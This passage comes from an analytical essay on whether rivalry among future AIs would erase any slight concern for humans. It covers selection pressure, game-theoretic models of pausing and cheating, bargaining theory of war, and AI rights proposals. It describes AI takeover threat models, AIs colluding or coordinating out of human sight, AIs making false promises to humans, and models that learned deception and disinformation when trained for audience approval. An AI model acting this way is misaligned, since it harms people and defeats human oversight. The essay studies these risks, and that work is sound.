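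He doesn't think this is enough. Minds also change by learning, gaining new abilities or exchanging parts with one another, and the results may be impossible to predict. As a partial remedy, he suggests that an agent could give others, or even an earlier copy of itself, the authority to reverse any change to it that it wouldn't have approved of beforehand. This would help against unintended changes of values, but less against the deliberate deletion of a value under pressure from rivals, because the earlier copy would face the same rivals and might agree to the deletion.

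Error correction also does nothing about AIs that never cared about humans. Bostrom similarly argues that even if eudaemonic agents could prevent all mutations, some of today's humans would happily give up leisure to copy themselves endlessly, and their copies would multiply.

Another problem is that developers train most new AI models instead of copying old ones exactly, so there may be no stored goal to protect. Christiano conceded that training can remove kindness where it is a liability, based on the one argument against kind AIs that he found compelling. According to that argument, evolution shaped people's kindness while they were not very clever, and they might eventually have stopped being kind if it had kept shaping them as they became much cleverer. Developers do keep training AIs as they become more capable.

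One commenter argued that if selection is weak, AIs that fail to coordinate might even turn out kinder than AIs that coordinate, because some of them would keep small leftover values that nobody had selected against or removed. This is possible, but it would help humans survive only if the lineages with those values also kept enough territory to act on them.

### Competition and cooperation among equals

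Millidge argued in a December 2025 keynote that competition could preserve something like human values. He started with plankton, which live in a nearly uniform ocean under intense competition. A great many species of plankton coexist, so competition doesn't always leave a single winner. One reason is that when a species becomes very common, others gain an advantage by specializing against it, which tends to limit its success. Millidge compares this to an alliance against a leading power. Among AIs, a similar effect might stop power maximizers from taking over everything.

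He argues that human kindness also came from competition. Groups that cooperated beat individuals who didn't, and affection, anger and envy help sustain cooperation. Anger, for example, leads people to punish cheats. Abstract values such as justice and duty are ways of passing on the same habits. He doesn't think slack creates good values, since most random departures from what works are bad. This view is more hopeful than Bostrom's because it means competition itself might make AIs cooperative.

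According to Millidge, this requires agents that have roughly equal power, can both gain from their dealings, have some way to prevent cheating, remember past behaviour, communicate well, and can't calculate everything.

The equality condition is the most damaging for us. Suppose helping someone takes *c* from the helper, and the other side's later help is worth *b* to the helper. In the simplest models of repeated dealings, cooperation can last if the chance of meeting again is greater than *c*/*b*. If help takes 1 and returns 3, that chance must be above one third. If the best humans can offer is worth only 0.5, it would have to be above 2, which is impossible. AIs might therefore be honest and generous with one another but treat people as people treat ravens, Hendrycks's example of a species that nobody bargains with. A commenter on the talk agreed that machines might behave in ways that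 resembled human values, but thought it a sleight of hand to call that behavior human values.

Humans could still benefit if AIs' kindness to one another extended to the weak, as human kindness does to some degree. Christiano pointed out that people can tell powerful agents from weak ones and relatives from strangers, and still care a little about all of them.

Whether AIs would extend moral rules to humans may depend on whether they can calculate exactly when to cooperate. Millidge thinks that a rule like "don't kill" is a shortcut that saves people from working out in each case whether killing would bring retaliation, and such a rule applies to weak and strong alike. If AIs had the resources to make these calculations, he thinks they might have a civilization without values in the sense that moral philosophers mean, and then no such rules would extend to humans.

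He has other doubts about his own case. One AI might become stronger than all the others combined, or AIs might read each other's minds so well that cheating became impossible and the values that prevent it disappeared. They might also merge instead of trading, or each pursue a single goal so different from the others' that they had little to trade.

Experiments with language models suggest that the outcome of selection depends partly on the starting point. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had groups of models play a game in which each could give resources to another, who received more than the giver lost. The most successful players passed into the next generation, and newcomers based their strategies on what the survivors had done. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups earned far more by cooperating than Gemini 1.5 Flash groups, which did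 better than GPT-4o groups. Results also varied between runs with the same model. The players were equals, though, so the experiment can't show how cooperative AIs would treat someone with nothing to give.

### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou tested how competition for human approval affects language models. Moloch is a popular name for competition that leaves everyone worse off. El and Zou had models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, while other language models played the audience and chose between competing messages. They then trained the writing models on the winning messages.

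| Contest | Gain from training | What else increased |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | Disinformation, by 22.3%, and populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%, and encouragement of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

These increases happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The percentages are relative, so they don't show how common the behaviour was at the start. A simulated audience may also be easier to fool than a real one.

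The experiment resembles breeding more than blind evolution, since the researchers ran every step and chose what to reward. It still produced behaviour they had told the models to avoid. Unlike a dog breeder, who can see whether a dog bites, an audience often can't tell whether a pitch is false. Boudry and Friederich's argument works best for traits the breeder can observe, and an AI's real attitude to people who have no power over it is very hard to observe.

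The gains also show that honesty can be a large handicap. A 6 percent sales advantage is about sixty million times the billionth that a slightly kind AI would give up for humans. An AI company could lose to a less honest competitor within a few product cycles, but a competitor that differed only in lacking this slight kindness would gain almost nothing.

### When the buyers are AIs

For now, people buy most of what AI companies sell, and they mostly prefer AIs that treat them well, so the covariance between kindness and success in Price's equation is probably positive. Hendrycks expects the opposite in the long run. He agrees that products spread more when they are useful to their users, but adds that seeming useful also helps.

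Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that markets, governments and culture serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AIs take over these roles, institutions could stop serving human interests without any AI attempting a takeover, and people could lose the influence needed to correct this.

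Suppose human buyers are a fraction *h* of the market. A kind AI gains an advantage *a* among them, and among AI buyers, who care only about price, it has a disadvantage *c*. Selection favours kindness as long as *h* × *a* is greater than (1 − *h*) × *c*, or

*h* > *c* / (*a* + *c*).

If *a* is 1 percent and *c* is 0.1 percent, selection works against kindness when humans make up less than about 9 percent of the market. If *c* is a billionth, that threshold falls to a ten-millionth of the market, and below it the pressure against kindness would be as weak as the handicap.

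The order of events might therefore help humans. Selection for AIs that treat people well would be strong at first, while people have money to spend, and the later selection against slight kindness would be very weak. But customers reward AIs for how they themselves are treated. An AI can be patient and helpful with paying customers without caring what happens to people who can't pay, a group that will include nearly everyone once AIs own nearly everything.

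## Agreements among rival AIs

An AI that slows down for humanity's sake loses ground only if its rivals don't slow down too, so an agreement among all of them to slow down would remove the handicap. The objection from rivalry therefore also needs the second half of premise 5, that AIs can't reach or keep such an agreement. Whether they can depends partly on what they are competing over.

### Contests that an agreement can end

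Some contests, such as arms races, leave every competitor worse off than a deal they could have made. Carlsmith calls these contests negative-sum and is optimistic that credible, lasting commitments could prevent many of them. Better technology might make such commitments easier, and nobody wants the waste for its own sake.

An agreement can't settle a contest when one side enjoys what the other wants to prevent, as a power-maximizing AI would enjoy burning galaxies. In an arms race, it can make sense to hold back in the hope that a rival will do the same, but Carlsmith compares doing so against a power maximizer to cooperating with a leopard. He worries that the limits he would place on such AIs could themselves lead to tyranny or stagnation.

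If at least some of the AIs care about humans, ruining Earth through industry is mostly negative-sum. An indifferent AI would boil the oceans only to keep up with its rivals, so it would lose almost nothing if they all slowed down for a month. An AI that wanted humans dead would object to the slowdown itself, and the others would have to contain it.

### A one-month pause by two rivals

Suppose two equal AIs, A and B, each double their industry every year, and Earth stays livable only if both stop growing for 30 days. Suppose also that a lead is fairly decisive (*m* = 10 in the contest formula), so an AI that pauses alone wins 36 percent of the time. The table gives each AI's chance of winning the reachable universe.

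| | B pauses | B keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A 50%, B 50%, humans live | A 36%, B 64%, humans die |
| **A keeps growing** | A 64%, B 36%, humans die | A 50%, B 50%, humans die |

If both AIs pause, neither falls behind the other. The prize shrinks slightly, but if each AI would give up a billionth of its resources for humans, it values the pause at about 67 times what it loses by pausing. Both therefore prefer pausing together to growing together.

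But each AI would do even better by growing while the other paused, because that would raise its chance of winning by 14 percentage points and it values humans at only a billionth of the prize. Pausing while the other grows gives the worst outcome. Growing is therefore the better move for each AI, whatever it expects the other to do, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

A penalty for cheating would change the result. Suppose inspectors have a probability *q* of catching a cheat immediately, and the cheat then forfeits *F* percentage points of its chance of winning. Cheating doesn't pay if

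*q* × *F* > (1 − *q*) × 14.

A forfeit of 1.6 points is enough to deter cheating if the chance of detection is 90 percent, but it has to be more than 14 points if the chance is 50 percent. The AIs could also pause for one day at a time and check on each other before continuing. A cheat that grew for a day before its rival noticed and started growing again would win only 50.5 percent of the time, so a forfeit of half a point would be enough to deter it.

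Factories would be fairly easy to inspect. By the time industry is close to overheating Earth, a month of secret growth by one of the two AIs would release about fifteen times as much heat as all of humanity's energy use does today. Research and military planning would be much easier to hide. An AI could idle its factories while it designed better ones or prepared an attack. An AI that was about to win would have the least reason to sign an agreement, because a pause would give its rival time to finish a defence.

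### Why rational parties still fight

Political scientists have long studied a similar puzzle about states. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that war destroys things, so both sides would be better off agreeing beforehand on the outcome the war would have produced. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and would lose a tenth of the prize's value by fighting. Each can expect 40 percent from a war, so both prefer any split that gives each side more than 40 percent. Fearon argues that an explanation of war has to show why the two sides couldn't find a split that both preferred. It isn't enough to point out that no world government prevents wars, or that a leader may expect to gain from one.

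Fearon finds two explanations convincing. The first is private information. Each side knows its own strength and determination better than the other does, and has a reason to exaggerate both to get a better deal. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, one of his examples, many Russians had a very low opinion of Japan's army, which was secretive about its strength.

AIs might escape part of this problem by letting rivals examine their code or run copies of them in tests. The online discussion *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* opens with doubts about both ideas. Reading another AI's code might be about as helpful as looking at a person's brain scan, and an AI would find it as hard as humans do to build a test environment that another clever AI couldn't recognize as a test or escape. Some secrets also lose their value when shared, such as a flaw in a rival's software, which the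 rival can fix once it knows about it.

Fearon's other convincing explanation is that neither side can commit to keeping a deal. Suppose A and B are equal today, but A has found a faster way to build factories and will have an 80 percent chance of winning a war next month. As before, each side would lose a tenth of the prize's value by fighting. B can expect 40 percent of the prize if it attacks now. If it waits, it can get at most 30 percent, because A could then get 70 percent by fighting. A would gladly promise B 40 percent forever, but next month it would have no reason to keep the promise, so B attacks.

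This explanation probably matters most for AIs, because their relative strength could change quickly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's analysis to the race between countries to build advanced AI, and also finds that the inability to commit is the greater danger. Punishing an AI for breaking a promise may be harder than punishing a person, who has only one body. A program that can copy itself onto computers anywhere might easily evade a penalty.

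Fearon is less convinced by a third explanation, that some prizes can't be divided, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. Rivals can usually compensate the loser with something else, or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are commitment problems. Suppose A would win a war with a probability of 90 percent, and the two sides instead roll a ten-sided die that gives A the same chance. If A loses the roll, it can still go to war, which raises its overall chance of winning to 99 percent. B would therefore be foolish to agree to the roll unless something made A accept the result.

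Indivisible prizes should be the least troublesome of Fearon's three problems for AIs. Rival AIs could easily divide sunlight and galaxies, and they could give even supreme power, which looks indivisible, to a successor that served both sides.

### Building one successor together

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, compares cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two companies in a mailing-list message, *trade or merge?* (Dai 2008). Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because neither knows everything the other does. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems but have more trouble with employees who pursue their own interests. Dai thought merging might suit AIs much better, because they could create a third AI to succeed them and pursue the goals of both.

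One version of the procedure has four steps:

1. The two AIs bargain over a design for the successor.
2. They build it in a place that both can watch.
3. They hand over their resources to it gradually.
4. They shut themselves down, and the successor pursues their combined goals.

Neither AI has to prove that it is trustworthy, because both can watch the successor being built. This would solve the commitment problem in the example above. Before A became stronger, the two could replace themselves with a successor that gave B's goals a weight of 40 percent, so A would no longer exist to break its promise. But either AI might hide a flaw in the design that favoured its own goals, and the flaw could be very hard to find. Most AIs today are also neural networks without a written list of goals to combine, so they would have to train a successor on some agreed compromise.

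A joint successor might treat humans well even if only a few of its makers cared about them. Suppose the kind AIs hold a share *φ* of the weight in its goals and would each give up a fraction *k* of their resources for humans, while the others are indifferent. If sparing humans takes a fraction *s* of everything the successor will own, it spares them when

*φ* × *k* > *s*.

If *k* is a billionth and *s* is 1.5 parts in a hundred billion, the loss from a month's delay, then *φ* must exceed about 1.5 percent. One slightly kind AI among 66 equals would be enough, and it wouldn't have to negotiate side payments with each of the others. But one AI with an equally strong wish to see humans gone would cancel its influence.

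AIs that would spare humanity might have trouble merging with their rivals. A participant in a discussion of whether AIs would coordinate well suggested that AIs with simple values, such as making paperclips, could more easily write down and combine their goals. A faint concern for humans is likely to be part of a messy collection of values. An AI that lets humans shut it down or change its goals would be an especially awkward partner, since those humans could undo the merger. If merging gives AIs an advantage, the pressure to merge may therefore favour AIs that humans don't control.

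### Whether the AIs would include humans

AIs that can make binding deals might make them only with one another. Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals living alongside humanity. He thinks they would obviously cooperate with each other and not with humans, because humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so can't take part in the agreements. Others took up this argument when discussing Hanson's essay *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*

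Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded AI Futures, has compared agreements among rival AIs to the way rival European powers divided much of the world among themselves. He imagines a prophet among a colonized people who expects that, if his people sign treaties and rely on the balance of power, the laws that keep peace between Europeans will protect them too, and says the prophet would have been "disastrously wrong."

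*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes conquerors who succeeded while fighting their own side. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, on an expedition his superiors had not authorized. He had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. By the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. The Spanish later broke their treaties with those allies and took control of the whole region. Francisco Pizarro, who invaded the Inca empire with 168 soldiers, also fought a civil war against other conquistadors.

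Kokotajlo notes that he is not a historian and that such cases prove nothing about AI. The cases are better evidence that rivals can take control together than that those rivals would kill everyone. But the Spanish wanted labour and tribute from the people they conquered, so they had a reason to keep them alive that AIs with robots would not have.

Some Spaniards did care about the conquered. In 1542 the Spanish crown, influenced by the friar Bartolomé de las Casas, passed laws to restrict the forced labour of native people. Colonists in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy who tried to enforce the laws, and the crown withdrew some of the most important provisions. A slightly kind AI would face a similar problem if its rivals refused to accept limits.

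Kokotajlo also explains why alliances between humans and some of the AIs might not last. Humans and all but one of the AIs could join to defeat the remaining AI, but the winners would then have to decide whom to exclude next. Suppose humans start with a tenth of the coalition's strength and don't grow, while its AIs double in strength every year. After five years, humans provide about a third of one percent of the coalition's strength, and they may be more of a burden than a help. AIs might also win human support more easily with false promises than with honest ones.

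Hanson answered that humans build AIs and bring them into human society, each one working for particular people at first, whereas horses never built humans or put them to work. Kokotajlo responded by imagining Atlantis, an island whose people buy European goods and hire European workers from 1500 onwards. Their religion lets them use European technology but forbids them to understand it. By 1800, Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy. Kokotajlo thinks the islanders would lose power long before then, even though the Europeans had arrived as servants and employees. This is a strong argument that a gradual start doesn't guarantee safety, but it depends on the newcomers being loyal to each other and not to their employers.

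A commenter under *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* expects AIs that partly share human values to form a coalition with humanity, and selfish AIs to form a weaker one because they have so little in common with one another. The commenter compares this with the Second World War, when a commitment to democracy helped hold the Allies together. AIs that are only slightly kind, though, would share a goal that each values at only a billionth of its resources, and they might abandon the coalition for a small gain elsewhere.

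Training could help AIs cooperate with each other before anyone knows whom they will side with. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* observes that developers already train AIs to work together on coding projects too large for one of them, and that it would be odd to expect AIs to cooperate with humans but not with each other. According to *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, very capable AIs might not need to communicate to cooperate. If each could predict how the others reason, they could act as if they had made a deal, even if humans read all their messages.

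### Law and property as protection

Humans could be safer if agreements between AIs took the form of laws that covered everyone. For this reason, Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, who also worked on the model of attack and defence times, propose giving AIs legal rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They expect most human-level AIs to pursue goals that humans don't want. They argue that humans and such AIs face a prisoner's dilemma by default, in which each side's best move is to disempower or destroy the other, even though both would lose a great deal.

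*AI Rights for Human Safety* recommends giving AIs the basic rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, which companies already have. A right not to suffer needless harm, like the one that protects some animals, would do little to prevent conflict. Contracts and property would let humans and AIs make many small trades over a long period. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from these trades to be far greater than those from war, so neither side would want to end the trade. Trade tends to keep countries at peace in the same way.

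The argument depends on trade with humans remaining valuable. Suppose trade brings an AI 1 unit this year and every year after, and the AI values each year's income 5 percent less than the previous year's. The whole stream is worth 20 units, so the AI won't start a war that would gain it less than that. If the value of human work halves every year, the stream is worth only 1.9 units.

Matthew Barnett (2024) recommended the article *AI Rights for Human Safety* to an online forum, writing that it matched many of his own thoughts. His argument for peace, which does not depend on human labour, is that AIs could become much richer than humans by lawful work and would have little reason to rob people who were no threat to them. He thinks AIs would also need secure property to protect themselves from other AIs. Societies don't confiscate the wealth of everyone over 80, partly because younger people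 would wonder whether they were next. AIs will also become obsolete as newer ones replace them, and they might see humans as simply the oldest generation. Humans could then live on investments and pensions.

Hanson has made a similar case by comparing a future with robots to a country one might retire to. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they mainly want the inhabitants to respect their property. If robots used the same law with humans as among themselves, humans could live comfortably for a long time even if the robots didn't share human values.

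This protection is weakest while humans still own a lot. If humans owned half of the world's wealth, AIs could double their own by seizing it, which might be worth the damage to the rule of law. If humans owned a billionth of everything, taking it would gain the AIs only a billionth, and even a tiny risk of weakening their own property rights would deter them.

European powers and their settlers had well-developed property law but didn't apply it equally to the people they colonized. In 1823, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that Native nations had a right to occupy their land but could not sell it to private buyers. AIs could similarly write laws that protected every owner except humans. Because that exception would be easy to define, it need not make any AI fear for its own property.

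AIs that could merge might also have no use for law. Humans would be safest under Barnett's and Hanson's proposals if AIs could cooperate well enough to maintain courts, but not well enough to settle everything privately. Even then, the courts would have to cover more than ownership, because an AI could overheat the planet without taking anyone's property. To prevent that, humans would need to be able to sue the AI for the damage and collect. This is another reason to let AIs own property, since humans couldn't collect from an AI that owned nothing.

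### How early the agreement has to come

Waste heat sets one deadline for AIs to agree on limits. They would have about nine years if their industry doubled every year, or about nine weeks if it doubled every week. Today's AIs can't merge, and their ability to make binding agreements will probably improve gradually. But AIs clever enough to double an economy in a week should also be quicker to work out how to trust each other, so a shorter deadline wouldn't necessarily be harder to meet.

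War could prevent an agreement among AIs, or lead to one too late to save people. Fighting shows each side how strong the other is, which makes a settlement easier as the war goes on. If AIs had to fight over Earth's factories to learn who would win, people might die before peace talks began. The AIs could instead fight mostly by hacking and manoeuvring for position, and the side that saw it was beaten could give up in return for a smaller share of the future. A war like that might do little harm to people.

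AIs would have much longer to sign a treaty under selection. If kind but impatient AIs start as half the population and leave 1 percent fewer successors each generation, their share will take about 415 generations to fall below the 1.5 percent needed to influence a joint successor. A treaty signed before then could preserve a small concern for humans indefinitely, while one signed after the last kind AI had disappeared would preserve the remaining AIs' indifference.

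An agreement that no member can break and no outsider can challenge makes the AIs a singleton, meaning a single decision-maker at the highest level. Members can again use resources for purposes other than competing, and each loses only its share of the tiny amount the group gives up by sparing humanity. Humans would then depend on what the agreement provided for them.
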